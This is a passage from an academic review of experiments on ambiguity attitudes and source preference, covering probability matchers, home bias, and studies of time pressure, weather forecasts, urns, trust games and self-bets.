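Methods that infer beliefs from choices avoid that problem, but Gutierrez and Kemel argue that they still don't give a measure of source preference that researchers can compare across people. Their example has two American investors, one an expert in telecommunications and the other in food, who are considering shares of AT&T and British Telecom. Both investors have the same source function for each share, Prelec's curve with α = 0.5 and with β = 1.2 for AT&T and 1.4 for British Telecom. They differ only in their attitudes to known odds. The telecommunications expert takes known probabilities at face value, while the food expert weights them by a curve with α = 0.6 and β = 1.1.

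The telecommunications expert and the food expert weight the shares identically, but their matching probabilities would differ. For events with a probability of one half, the telecommunications expert's would be about 0.37 and 0.31, and the food expert's about 0.43 and 0.33. The gap is 6 points for the first and 9 points for the second, which makes the food expert's home bias look stronger. The gaps differ because matching probabilities express attitudes in units of known probability, and a point of known probability is not worth the same to both investors.

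Comparing the parameters of source functions does not solve the problem. The table shows three pairs of shares from Gutierrez and Kemel's scenarios. Within each pair, α is the same and β differs by 0.2. The last column gives the probability at which a bet on the preferred share is as good as a bet on the other share at a probability of one half.

| Investor | Preferred share | Other share | β for the two shares | α | Equally good probability |
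|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications expert | AT&T | British Telecom | 1.2 and 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Food expert | Coca-Cola | Danone | 1.2 and 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Telecommunications expert | British Telecom | Danone | 1.4 and 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The same gap in β corresponds to 11 points of probability in the first pair, 8 in the second and 10 in the third. The food expert gives up less probability for Coca-Cola because she is more sensitive to likelihood there, so a small loss offsets the difference in weight.

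### The probability matcher

Gutierrez and Kemel propose to measure the quantity in the last column directly. For two sources A and B with source functions w_A and w_B, they define a function φ by

w_B(p) = w_A(φ(p)), so that φ(p) = w_A⁻¹(w_B(p)).

Let φ(p) be the probability of an A event at which a person is indifferent between betting on it and betting on a B event with probability p. Baillon and colleagues later named φ the pmatcher, or probability matcher. If φ(p) is less than p, she accepts a lower chance of winning to bet on A, and the difference p − φ(p) is her source premium. If φ(p) = p for every p, she treats the sources alike, though she may be averse to ambiguity about both. When A has known probabilities, φ(p) is the matching probability, so the probability matcher extends that idea to two ambiguous sources.

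Researchers can estimate it from matching probabilities by pairing each B event with the A event that has the same matching probability. The person's weighting of known odds affects both events equally, so it cancels out.

Certainty equivalents work the same way. Suppose a student prices bets of €1,000 on the temperature in Paris at €300 when the event has a probability of 0.25 and €450 when it has a probability of 0.5. She prices the same bet on a foreign temperature event with a probability of 0.5 at €390. By interpolation, she would also pay €390 for a bet on a Paris event with a probability of about 0.40, so her φ(0.5) is 0.40 and her premium for Paris is 10 percentage points. If her utility of money is the same for both sources, as the urn experiment of 2011 suggested, bets with the same prize and the same price must have the same weight, so the researcher doesn't need to know her utility.

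Two numbers summarise the function, both taken at a probability of one half:

relative preference for A = 1 − 2φ(0.5)

relative insensitivity to B = 1 − φ′(0.5)

The first is twice the source premium at one half. The second measures how much less a change in likelihood counts for B events than for A events. If it is 0.3, a ten-point increase in the probability of a B event counts as much as a seven-point increase for an A event.

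When the source functions or the matching probabilities lie on straight lines, both numbers follow from the indexes a and b of the two sources:

relative preference for A = (b_B − b_A) / (1 − a_A)

relative insensitivity to B = (a_B − a_A) / (1 − a_A)

The average student with real payment in the 2011 experiment had a = 0.39 and b = −0.01 for Paris temperature, and a = 0.29 and b = 0.06 for foreign temperature. The relative preference for Paris is 0.07/0.61 = 0.11, and the relative insensitivity to the foreign temperature is −0.10/0.61 = −0.16. This student would find a foreign event with probability 0.5 about as attractive as a Paris event with probability 0.44.

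Relative preference is calculated by dividing the difference in aversion by the person's sensitivity to the reference source A, so a small gap in b can correspond to a considerable preference when people respond weakly to likelihood. Among the Dutch investors, for example, the gap of 0.05 between the familiar share and the MSCI World index would amount to a relative preference of roughly 0.14, or 7 points of probability.

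The same division makes the measure unreliable when a_A is close to 1, because a small error in b then produces a huge premium. If a_A equals 1, the function cannot be calculated, because every A event is equally attractive. About a quarter of the Dutch investors had an index above 1 for each asset. Estimating a probability matcher for such people requires a model of errors like the one in the Dutch panel.

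Probability matchers can also be combined. In the scenarios above, the telecommunications expert finds a 0.50 chance on Danone as good as a 0.40 chance on British Telecom, and a 0.40 chance on British Telecom as good as a 0.29 chance on AT&T. One can therefore derive her matcher between Danone and AT&T from the other two without asking her more questions.

### Three datasets

Gutierrez and Kemel estimated the function for three groups, each of which judged a local and a foreign source.

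- Study A reuses the 2011 data on Paris and foreign temperature, from both the group with real payment and the hypothetical group.
- In Study B, 94 people bet on what the approval ratings of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the American president, Donald Trump, would be a month later. The researchers found equally likely ranges by bisection and then measured matching probabilities for a prize of €100. Each participant had a 10 percent chance that one choice would be played for real.
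- In Study C, 201 people from the participant pool of the business school INSEAD priced hypothetical €20 bets online on the temperature in Paris and in Belgrade. The events were 18 degrees or below, between 18 and 22 degrees, above 22 degrees, and the complements of these, so that the bets formed a belief hedge.

The statistical model assumes that people make random errors and that their parameters vary around a group average. Its starting point is that everyone is neutral and treats both sources alike, so the estimates show a difference only if the data outweigh this starting point. The table gives the average estimates with their 95 percent intervals.

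| Dataset | People | Relative preference for the local source | Relative insensitivity to the foreign source | Share preferring the foreign source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, everyone | 62 | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.13) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.06) | about 47% |
| A, real payment only | 31 | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.18) | −0.21 (−0.29 to −0.10) | about 22% |
| B, approval ratings | 94 | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.38) | 0.35 (0.25 to 0.45) | about 20% |
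| C, Paris and Belgrade | 201 | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | about 30% |

Gutierrez and Kemel report the shares for Studies B and C. The shares for Study A follow from the estimated mean and spread if preferences are normally distributed. The same calculation gives 22 and 32 percent for Studies B and C.

For the students with real payment, the estimates are close to the 0.11 and −0.16 that follow from the 2011 averages, although Gutierrez and Kemel did not use the five extra questions about utility. Both average differences disappear when the hypothetical group is added, so that group's average differences must have had the opposite signs. Gutierrez and Kemel take the result for all 62 students as a warning that an average of zero can hide strong preferences in opposite directions. The result may also reflect poor data, because the hypothetical group's answers about foreign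 temperature were the only ones in 2011 to fail the test of uniformity.

Average preference for the local source is positive in all three studies, but the difference in sensitivity between the sources is positive in some studies and negative in others. The next table shows how probable a local event must be to be as attractive as a foreign event with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, calculated from the average parameters and Prelec's curve.

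| Dataset | Foreign event, 0.1 | Foreign event, 0.5 | Foreign event, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, real payment only | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| B, approval ratings | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| C, Paris and Belgrade | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

In Study B, the average participant gave up 18 percentage points of probability to bet on Macron's rating instead of Trump's when winning was likely, and nothing when it was unlikely. The 2011 comparison of two urns showed the same pattern. In Study A, the students preferred Paris only for unlikely and moderately likely events. A general preference for the local source would not predict either pattern.

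### How far the three studies can be trusted

Study B has by far the largest effects, but a president's rating is an odd example of a foreign source. Participants may have disliked betting on Trump for reasons unrelated to the distance between France and the United States. Every bet also paid out only if the rating was at or below some level. The researchers therefore did not observe the preference for both sides of a bet that makes home bias puzzling, and the result depends on assuming that each rating is a uniform source. Because the ratings are precise only to one point, a person who expects a rating to stay within a band of four or five points also cannot divide that band accurately into eighths, and the resulting errors in her inferred probabilities could flatten her measured response to likelihood.

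Study C is the best of the three tests of preference because it has bets on both sides of every event and the largest sample. Its estimated premium is small, 3 points at a probability of one half. The estimated relative insensitivity is also small, and about 40 percent of the participants were more sensitive to Belgrade than to Paris. The choices were hypothetical, and the model inferred each person's beliefs and attitudes from only six prices per city.

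In all three studies the same people judged both sources, so the comparison effect that Fox and Tversky described may have strengthened the preference for the local source.

The evidence that people are less sensitive to foreign sources is weaker than the evidence that they prefer local ones. It consists of one large effect with a doubtful source and one very small effect. The students with real payment in Study A were instead more sensitive to foreign sources on average, which Gutierrez and Kemel find surprising. The foreign place differed from student to student in that study, which may explain why preferences varied so much but not why average sensitivity was higher.

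For individuals, though, the model estimated relative insensitivity more precisely than relative preference. In the belief-hedge formulas, the insensitivity index a was the noisier of the two, so which measure is more reliable depends on the questions and the statistical model.

### Familiarity without an information advantage

People may prefer local sources because of familiarity itself or because of what they know about familiar things. In a preliminary draft, *Experimental Evidence of Source Preference*, Chew, Li and Sagi (2023) separate the two explanations with what they call a trailing digit design. The last digit of a share price is close to random for any company, so knowing the company does not help predict it. If someone still prefers to bet on the last digit of a familiar share, an information advantage cannot explain the choice.

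In four of their experiments, people showed a bias towards the familiar in their portfolios and in how they valued shares and market indexes. In another experiment, with investors in Hong Kong, home bias in actual shareholdings was linked to this familiarity bias but not to ambiguity aversion. This agrees with the Rotterdam experiment, in which ambiguity aversion for an urn poorly predicted ambiguity aversion for other sources. If the finding holds, measuring ambiguity aversion only with urns will miss the part of the attitude that matters for home bias.

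Someone who prefers familiar bets could still hold foreign shares to reduce her overall risk. But in the model in *Rich Mixture Set Process Preference And Home Bias* (2023), an investor who consistently prefers domestic risks to foreign risks with the same distribution always has a home bias in her portfolio. The model takes this preference as given, so it applies whether or not the preference comes from familiarity.

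## Experiments that change what people know about a source

Lotito and colleagues found that students in Rome responded less to likelihood when they bet on the interest rate spread than when they bet on an urn. The students may have thought the spread was hard for anyone to predict, or they may have found its chances harder to work out. Comparing the two sources cannot separate these explanations, because a bond market and an urn differ in what people know about them and how much thought they require. Some experiments therefore keep the source fixed and change only people's information or the time they have to think.

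These experiments bear mainly on index a, which measures insensitivity to likelihood, because researchers disagree about what insensitivity is. It may be a processing limit: people lack the time, attention or ability to turn differences in likelihood into differences in choice. Or it may reflect how they perceive the source. Someone who knows little about a source considers a wide range of probabilities possible, so she does not rely much on any one of them.

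If insensitivity comes from processing, cutting people's thinking time should raise it, even if they know just as much about the source. If it comes from perception, taking away information about the source should raise it, even if people have all the time they want.

### Twenty-five seconds per question

When Baillon and colleagues introduced the six-question belief hedge, they tested it on 104 students in Rotterdam who bet on the AEX index. In each question, a student chose between winning €20 if the index moved by a certain amount during the session, which lasted about 25 minutes, and winning €20 with a known probability. After some practice, each student answered two rounds of eight questions. Each round contained the six questions of the hedge and two repeats to check consistency.

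The researchers randomly assigned 62 students to a group that had 25 seconds per question in the first round and no time limit in the second. The other 42 had no time limit in either round. Five students in the time-pressure group missed a deadline, which left 99 to analyse.

In the first round, the average index a was 0.15 without a time limit and 0.34 with one, a difference of 0.19 (95 percent interval roughly 0.01 to 0.37). In the second round, the time-pressure group had no limit, and their average was about 0.17, close to the other group's.

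Without the limit, index b was about −0.07, which means slight ambiguity seeking. The limit changed it by about 0.02, with a standard error of 0.05, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on aversion, but not one as large as the effect on insensitivity.

A matching probability compares the AEX bet with known odds, so a loss of concentration that weakened students' responses to both equally would leave index a unchanged. The time limit must have weakened their response to the AEX events more than their response to known probabilities. One likely reason is that a student can read a known probability off the screen but has to estimate how likely the AEX is to rise by more than 0.2 percent.

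Another possibility is that some students guessed. Under the time limit, students answered the repeated questions less consistently, and they more often valued an event above a larger event that contained it. If a little over a fifth of the answers were guesses that ignored the event and averaged 50 percent, the average a would rise from 0.15 to 0.34. Index b would move only from −0.07 to about −0.05, because guesses around 50 percent show neither aversion nor seeking. Guessing alone could therefore produce the finding that time pressure affects a but not b. Guessing for lack of time is still a failure of processing, but it is unrelated to how ambiguous the AEX seemed.

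In their published abstract, Baillon and colleagues write that people under time pressure "become more insensitive (perceive more ambiguity)", as if insensitivity and perceived ambiguity were the same. They could be, because someone in a hurry may remember less of what she knows about share prices and therefore consider more probabilities possible. But the students had the same information about the AEX with and without the time limit, so on this account perceived ambiguity depends on what comes to mind in 25 seconds as well as on the source.

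Thinking time may also affect aversion, since the participants in Gawryluk and Krawczyk's experiment became less pessimistic when they reconsidered. They valued bets in money, so some of that change may reflect a change in their attitude to risk. But it was larger for the unknown urn, which suggests that their attitude to ambiguity changed too.

### Weather in four days and in eight weeks

Henkel (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, tested the perception reading by asking people how much ambiguity they perceived and comparing their answers with their bets. The University of Bonn's laboratory recruited 126 people, almost all students, for an online session. They bet on the change in average temperature from one day to the next. In one set of questions, the three basic events were a fall of more than 1.8 degrees, a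 rise of more than 1.8 degrees, and anything in between. A second set used cutoffs of −1 and 1.5 degrees.

Each participant answered both sets for weather four days ahead and for weather eight weeks ahead, in random order. Forecasts are much less reliable for the later date, so people have worse information about the same source. The prize was always €10. Henkel ran the lotteries with known odds when the weather settled the other bets, and paid out both at the same time, so impatience could not favour either option.

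Participants also stated how precise their beliefs were. They first gave their best guess of the probability of each of the three basic events, and the guesses had to add up to 100 percent. For each guess, they then moved a slider between "absolutely imprecise" and "absolutely precise", and the screen showed the implied range of probabilities. For example, a guess of 30 percent might become a range from 20 to 40 percent, which has a width of 0.20. Henkel measured perceived ambiguity as the average width for the three events. Participants earned nothing for these answers because the researcher has no true value to check them against.

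The table gives the averages for the 113 people in the main analysis. Henkel excluded the others mainly because they repeatedly valued single events above combinations that contained those events. Including the excluded people did not change the results.

| Weather | Cutoffs (degrees) | Perceived ambiguity | Insensitivity a | Aversion b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four days ahead | −1.8 and 1.8 | 0.27 | 0.46 | −0.13 |
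| Four days ahead | −1 and 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.51 | −0.13 |
| Eight weeks ahead | −1.8 and 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.14 |
| Eight weeks ahead | −1 and 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.11 |

People perceived more ambiguity in the distant weather and were less sensitive to its likelihoods, while their slight liking for ambiguity did not change. Those whose perceived ambiguity rose more also tended to lose more sensitivity. The two changes correlated at 0.49 for the first set of events and 0.43 for the second. Henkel divided the participants into quarters by how much their perceived ambiguity rose from the near to the distant weather. For the first set, index a, which measures insensitivity, changed by an average of −0.03 in the lowest quarter and 0.47 in the highest.

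Perceived ambiguity and insensitivity were also correlated across people (0.40 to 0.54). Correcting for measurement error raised the correlations to 0.51 for the distant weather and 0.63 for the near weather. Perceived ambiguity and aversion were unrelated overall (a correlation of −0.02).

This is the most direct evidence that insensitivity depends on how people see a source. It is harder to attribute to difficulty processing the questions, because they had the same format and participants had no time limit. Someone who just found the questions difficult should do about equally badly for both dates. The 2024 article describes the evidence as "suggesting a causal relationship".

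### Insensitivity that perceived ambiguity does not explain

Henkel tested a formal model in which a person's insensitivity index equals the width of her probability ranges, and rejected this equality. The two measures differed by about 0.3 for the typical participant and were within 0.1 of each other for only 16 to 27 percent of participants.

Averaged over the two sets of events in the table, insensitivity (index a) was 0.485 for the near weather and 0.665 for the distant weather, while perceived ambiguity was 0.27 and 0.45. Insensitivity therefore exceeded perceived ambiguity by 0.215 in both cases. A fixed limit on processing would produce this pattern if it added about 0.2 to everyone's insensitivity, whatever they knew about the weather. But people may also understate the width of their ranges, for instance because they dislike looking unsure, and a constant understatement would produce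 the same gap.

A regression across people gives a consistent result. It predicts an insensitivity of 0.32 for someone who reports no ambiguity, and 0.70 more for someone who reports the maximum. Errors in the slider answers flatten this relation, so 0.32 is probably too high. However, errors that average out to zero would not affect the gap between the averages.

Henkel's data also suggest that average aversion (index b), rather than aversion per unit of perceived ambiguity, stayed constant when the source changed. In the same model, b is perceived ambiguity multiplied by a fixed taste for or against it. If insensitivity measures perceived ambiguity and the average taste had stayed constant, the rise in insensitivity would have moved b from −0.13 to about −0.18. Instead, b stayed at about −0.13, though these averages could hide opposite changes in different people.

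### Objections to the weather experiment

Better information changes people's beliefs as well as their perceived ambiguity. Four days ahead, someone who has seen a forecast may be fairly sure that it will get warmer, while eight weeks ahead she has little reason to expect a rise more than a fall. If matching probabilities follow a curve, lopsided beliefs lower the measured index a. In the earlier example with Prelec's curve, they lowered it by 0.12, two-thirds of the 0.18 by which Henkel's average rose. But that example assumed a belief of 0.8 in one event, and few participants can have been so sure of a temperature change four days ahead, so this effect probably explains only a small part of the rise.

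It is also unclear what the slider measures. The economists Enke and Graeber explain insensitivity as a result of cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about which choice is best for her. Someone in doubt moves towards a default answer, so her choices respond weakly to likelihood even when she knows the odds. In the 2023 version of the paper, Henkel contrasts this account with the perception reading and notes that Enke and Graeber's measure mixes insensitivity with aversion, while the belief hedge separates them.

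But Henkel modelled the slider on theirs, and a participant who moves it towards "imprecise" could mean either that the weather is unpredictable or that she doesn't trust her own guess. The second meaning is close to cognitive uncertainty. Both kinds of doubt could easily be greater for weather eight weeks ahead, so the experiment shows that insensitivity follows people's stated doubt, but does not fully show whether they doubt the weather's predictability or their own guesses.

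Asking about beliefs and bets in one session may have strengthened the link, because people may try to give consistent answers. The correlation between the two measures rose from 0.42 in the first part of the session to 0.56 in the fourth, which would fit this explanation but would also fit people getting better at using the slider and the choice lists.

Henkel suggests that perceived ambiguity explains why investors in the Dutch survey were less sensitive to Bitcoin than to the MSCI World index. That example is weak because the averages for the two assets were almost the same. The survey's lower insensitivity for familiar shares would have been a better example.

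### Learning from price histories

In *The effect of learning on ambiguity attitudes* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2018), participants bet on newly listed shares, and the researchers varied how much of the price history they saw. Shares have no past prices when they are first listed, so the experimenter can control what people learn about them.

The participants perceived substantial ambiguity and responded too weakly to likelihood. Wrong beliefs did not cause this insensitivity, because their subjective probabilities were close to the true frequencies. They showed only a little pessimism and ambiguity aversion. As they received more information, their behaviour moved towards expected utility, but it still deviated substantially even with the most information.

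There was little pessimism to remove, so most of the movement towards expected utility probably came from greater sensitivity to likelihood. This agrees with the weather experiment, where people with better information were also more sensitive.

The deviations that remained are harder to interpret. They could reflect a limit on how people process information, which more information would not remove. They could also reflect ambiguity that people reasonably still perceive, because even a long price history doesn't reveal the probability that a share will rise. People also deviate from expected utility when they know the probabilities, as the students in the 2011 experiments did, and a longer price history would not change that.

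### Samples from an urn

An experimenter can control exactly how much people know about an urn. In one experiment, 98 students at a European business school each bet on 11 covered urns, with 100 red and black balls in every urn. A die throw determined the number of red balls, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. For one urn, students knew only this procedure. For the other ten, they also saw the results of between one and 12 draws, with the ball returned after each draw.

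Each student gave matching probabilities for both red and black, so beliefs about the mixture cancel out of the measure of ambiguity aversion. The researchers measured what remained unknown by the variance of the probability of drawing red, given the sample. For a sample of two red and six black balls, the variance is 0.019, and one more black ball in the sample lowers it to 0.017.

On average, students were more averse to urns they knew less about (p < 0.001). Of the 98 students, 73 became more averse as they knew less, while 23 became less averse. Forty students liked ambiguity when little was unknown and disliked it when more was unknown. Such people can't be classed simply as ambiguity averse or not, even for one type of urn.

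The researchers then tested whether they could predict a student's aversion to an urn she had not yet valued. They fitted a line relating her aversion to the amount unknown for nine of the sampled urns and used it to predict her aversion to the tenth. The typical error was 0.12 to 0.20, depending on the urn. When they instead used her aversion to the urn without a sample as the prediction, the error was 0.26 to 0.29.

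This comparison favours the fitted line, which averages out errors over nine urns, while the alternative relies on one. A fairer alternative would be the student's average aversion to the nine urns, unadjusted for how much she knew about each. The tenth urn was also hardly a new source, since it was the same kind of urn with a different sample. It is still unknown whether the method could predict aversion to a foreign share from aversion to a domestic one, because nobody can calculate how much an investor doesn't know about a share the way they can for an urn.

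The urn result also conflicts with the weather experiment, in which worse information left aversion unchanged. One possible reason is the comparison effect that Fox and Tversky described. The students saw 11 urns with samples of visibly different sizes, which may have drawn attention to how little they knew about some of them. In the weather experiment, people answered all the questions about one date before moving on to the other.

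The urn experiment cannot show whether insensitivity also rose, because each urn had only two basic events.

### Processing or perception?

Both processing and perception are needed to explain the experiments on insensitivity. The best evidence for processing is that cutting the time for a question to 25 seconds raised index a by 0.19, although people's information stayed the same. For perception, the best evidence is that asking about the weather eight weeks ahead instead of four days ahead raised the index by 0.18 with no change in the time available.

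Earlier results are similarly divided. Dutch investors with more education and financial literacy had a lower index a, which suggests that ability matters, though they may also know more about investments. Perception more naturally explains why the investors' index was lower for familiar shares. In the Dutch panel, people's insensitivity to share prices carried over only partly to winter temperature. It should have carried over almost fully if insensitivity were only a limit on processing and the questions about the two sources were equally difficult.

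The Rotterdam experiment is hard to reconcile with the perception reading. Students knew no more about the ten viruses than about the ten colours in the urn, yet they were much more sensitive to likelihood for the viruses. If they treated the virus question as arithmetic, the difference came from how they processed the questions.

In trust and coordination games, Erazo and Kpegli (2024, *Ambiguity preferences and likelihood*) found that people were less sensitive when the possible events were unequally likely than when they were equally likely. They attribute this to the greater mental effort of forming beliefs about unequal events. They also argue that existing methods underestimate ambiguity attitudes for such events, which agrees with the lower index for lopsided beliefs in the example with Prelec's curve. Their explanation also fits the time-pressure experiment, since forming a belief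 takes much longer than reading a known probability.

Henkel argues that if insensitivity keeps people out of the stock market, reducing the ambiguity they perceive should make them more sensitive to likelihood and could affect their investments. But if about 0.2 of the index comes from processing, as the gap in the weather experiment suggests, some insensitivity would remain no matter how much people learned about shares. Simpler questions or more time might then help more than further information.

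An experiment that varied both time and information for the same people could show whether their effects on insensitivity are independent. If they are, a time limit should raise insensitivity by about as much for tomorrow's weather as for the weather in two months. If time pressure instead works by preventing people from using what they know, it should raise insensitivity more for tomorrow's weather, because people know more about it.

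## Other people as the source of uncertainty

Source preference is harder to identify when the uncertainty comes from people than when it comes from an urn, because other motives can produce the same choices. A partner in a game may profit when the bettor loses, and a bettor who suspects that her partner wants her to lose will think a win less likely, so her reluctance to bet comes from a belief. Someone who hates being cheated may avoid a bet because losing money to another person's selfishness hurts more than losing the same amount through bad luck. She is then avoiding a worse outcome rather than the uncertainty itself. Someone who bets on her own test score produces the event herself, and if she feels in control of the result, she may be glad to bet on it whatever she thinks of unknown probabilities in general.

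### Bets on a partner in a trust game

In a trust game, one player decides whether to rely on another. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2018), in *Trust as a decision under ambiguity*, used a version in which the first player can take €10 for each player or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses one of three options: €15 each; €10 for the first player and €18 for herself; or €8 for the first player and €22 for herself.

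The 182 participants in Rotterdam first decided whether to trust an anonymous partner. They then made bets that paid €15 if the partner had chosen a particular split, or one of two splits. Their answers gave the six matching probabilities of a belief hedge. The researchers added a third, middle split to an older two-option game because measuring insensitivity requires at least three events.

After dropping 20 people whose answers repeatedly violated monotonicity, the researchers found no aversion on average (b = −0.01) and an average insensitivity a of 0.23. The hedge also let them recover each person's beliefs. If matching probabilities lie on a straight line with slope 1 − a, the probability of an event E is

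p(E) = 1/2 + (m(E) − m(not E)) / (2(1 − a)),

where m is the matching probability. Someone with a = 0.25 who values "my partner splits equally" at 0.35 and the opposite at 0.53 therefore believes in an equal split with a probability of 0.38. These beliefs differed systematically between people. Those who chose the equal split themselves as second player thought it the likeliest choice for their partner, and those who chose the selfish split expected selfishness. Without a correction for beliefs, selfish people could have looked averse to betting on a partner's fairness.

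Both indexes helped predict who trusted. A person whose b was one standard deviation (0.17) higher was 8 percentage points less likely to trust. A one-standard-deviation rise in optimism about the partner raised the chance of trusting by 26 points for someone with a = 0 but by only 15 points for someone with a = 0.34, as expected if insensitive people act less on their beliefs. The experiment had no other source of uncertainty, so it cannot show whether people treat uncertainty about a partner differently from uncertainty about an urn.

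### Betrayal aversion or ambiguity

The older trust game came from the economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, who concluded in 2004 that people dislike being betrayed, in addition to losing the money. They asked each person for the lowest probability of meeting a trustworthy partner at which she would trust. If the actual share of trustworthy people was at least that high, she played the trust game, and otherwise she took the safe payoff. People demanded a higher probability when another person decided the outcome than when a chance device did. In a later paper, Bohnet, Zeckhauser and their co-authors argued that ambiguity could not explain this, because the stated minimum is only a cutoff, and the share is known by the time the cutoff is applied.

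Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, reply that people state their minimum before they learn the share, so they may see the whole procedure as one ambiguous gamble. Their example is a person who does not dislike betrayal and would trust at a known probability of 0.25. In the trust game, she half believes a hint that 29 percent of people are trustworthy, and otherwise thinks every share equally likely. She has no hint for the chance device. If she is ambiguity neutral, her best minimum is 0.25 in both cases. If she weights probabilities by Prelec's curve with α = 0.65 and β = 1.05, values that are common for known odds, her best minimum is 0.40 for the trust game and 0.31 for the chance device. With strong aversion (α = 1, β = 2), these minimums are 0.73 and 0.39. A person with the same attitude to both sources but different beliefs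 about them can therefore appear betrayal averse, though the example does not show that this happened in the original experiments.

### Marked cards, snacks and splits

To separate the explanations, Li and her co-authors randomly assigned 248 students to one of three sources. The first group bet on whether a card they had drawn from a deck of four showed A, B or C, without knowing how many cards had each letter. The second group bet on which of three snacks an anonymous partner would choose. The researchers call this social ambiguity, because a person decides but the bettor and the partner are not playing a game. The third group bet on a partner's choice in the trust game, which adds strategic ambiguity and the possibility of betrayal. Every group answered the same six belief-hedge questions for a prize of €15.

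| Source | People | Aversion b, mean | b, median | Insensitivity a, mean | a, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked card | 88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Partner's snack | 80 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Partner's choice in trust game | 80 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Students were less averse to ambiguity about the partner's snack (p = 0.02) and the partner's choice in the trust game (p < 0.001) than to ambiguity about the card. Aversion did not differ significantly between the two human sources (p = 0.16), so there was no sign of betrayal aversion. Insensitivity was higher for the trust game than for the card (p = 0.01) or the snack (p = 0.03), and did not differ between the card and the snack. Li and colleagues conclude that people dislike uncertainty about others less than uncertainty about a deck of cards, but find another person's strategic choice harder to judge.

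The medians for the card are what a neutral person would produce. The questions measured matching probabilities in steps of 0.06, so a neutral person who thinks the three letters equally likely would get 0.35 for each letter and 0.65 for each pair, which gives b = 0 and a = 0.10. The average aversion of 0.07 must therefore come from a minority of students. When beliefs are unequal, rounding can raise or lower a, so the true difference in insensitivity between the trust game and the card may be somewhat larger than 0.08.

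Each student saw only one source, so the differences cannot have come from comparing a familiar source with an unfamiliar one, as they could have in experiments where people judge both. But this design also means the data cannot show whether the same people are averse to both cards and partners.

The design guards against suspicion by having students bet both on and against every event, so that no event was bad for all their bets, and by having each student draw a sealed envelope at the start containing the question that would count. The researchers admit that the deck was not entirely free of human influence, since they had marked the cards themselves. A more serious limit is that the deck is an artificial source. In the earlier Rotterdam experiment, students were also less averse to Indian districts and viruses than to an urn, although no partner made a choice there. The low aversion to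 snacks may therefore reflect a particular dislike of urns and decks. Comparing partners with the weather or share prices would better test whether human sources are special.

The bets also removed much of what makes betrayal painful. A student could win €15 because her partner had chosen the selfish split. If a bet counted for payment, nobody was paid for the trust game, so the partner's selfishness neither cost her money nor earned the partner any. This makes b a cleaner measure of attitude to the source, but it does not show whether people suffer when a partner does take their money. In *What you don't know won't hurt you*, an experiment that kept the probability of betrayal fixed, people invested about a third less when they could find out that their partner had betrayed them. People can dislike this outcome and still have a neutral attitude to the partner as a source of uncertainty.

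### Coordinating with a partner or avoiding one

In *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) compared the same people's attitudes to human and non-human sources of uncertainty. Their 228 participants in Berlin played two games with an anonymous partner. In both games, one action paid €20 or €15 and the other paid €25 or €5. In the stag hunt, a player got the higher of her action's two amounts if her partner chose the same action, and in the entry game she got it if her partner chose the other one.

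Each participant named the lowest price she would accept to give up playing the action she had chosen, and did the same for the action she had rejected. She also stated how many of ten other participants would choose each action, and accurate answers raised her chance of a reward. In two further tasks, she priced lotteries with known odds and lotteries with unknown odds that the researchers had derived from Berlin weather data. The researchers controlled for beliefs by comparing the price for each game with the price for a lottery whose known probability equalled the stated belief.

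Their model gives a bet with payoffs x₁ ≥ x₂ the value

(π + α)u(x₁) + (1 − π − α)u(x₂) − δ,

where π is the stated probability of the higher payoff, α measures optimism and δ is a fixed dislike of the source. Among participants who gave consistent answers, the median δ was close to zero for the unknown lotteries and for both games. The median α was 0 for the unknown lotteries, −0.065 for the stag hunt and 0.214 for the entry game, so people seemed pessimistic when they needed to match their partner and optimistic when they needed to differ. Optimism was significantly higher for the entry game than for the other two sources.

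In terms of the two indexes, however, α in the games does not measure aversion. When the model evaluates the rejected action, it keeps the weight π + α on the same choice by the partner, although that choice now leads to the lower payoff. The weights on the partner's two possible choices therefore always add up to 1, as they do for someone with b = 0. Any dislike of the partner as a source can appear only in δ, and the experiment found none.

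A non-zero α may mean that people's prices reflect beliefs other than the ones they stated, but it may also be a sign of insensitivity. In the stag hunt, 64 percent of the consistent participants chose the more popular action, and in the entry game 80 percent did. Suppose someone with a = 0.5 and b = 0 chose the popular action and expected others to behave as these participants did. In the stag hunt she would give a 64 percent chance of a matching partner a weight of 0.57, and in the entry game she would give a 20 percent chance of a differing partner a weight of 0.35. She would look pessimistic by 0.07 in the first game and optimistic by 0.15 in the second, although her attitude was the same in both. Insensitivity would explain the pattern in this way only if people's stated beliefs were close to what others did.

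The data are also noisy. Bruttel and her co-authors excluded 102 of the 228 participants from their main sample, mostly because they had priced the action they chose below the one they rejected. The results for the full sample go in the same direction. Suspicion and betrayal matter less in these games than in the trust game, since both players choose at the same time and the prices do not affect the partner's choice. But the games always came last, so practice and fatigue could also contribute to any difference between the games and the unknown lotteries. Stanek and Krcal, in *Strategic uncertainty attitudes*, suggest that games also differ in how much strategic uncertainty they involve. If so, a partner in a stag hunt and a partner in an entry game should count as two sources.

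### Betting on one's own score

Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Gutierrez studied people's bets on themselves in *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* (2022). Participants solved Raven's matrices, which are visual pattern-completion puzzles, and then bet on their score and on their rank among other participants. Because the test was over before they bet, they could no longer influence the result, even if they felt some control over it.

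The researchers used the bisection method from the 2011 experiment on shares and temperatures to find the scores that each person thought she had a given chance of reaching, such as 25, 50 or 75 percent. They then measured her matching probabilities for reaching these scores.

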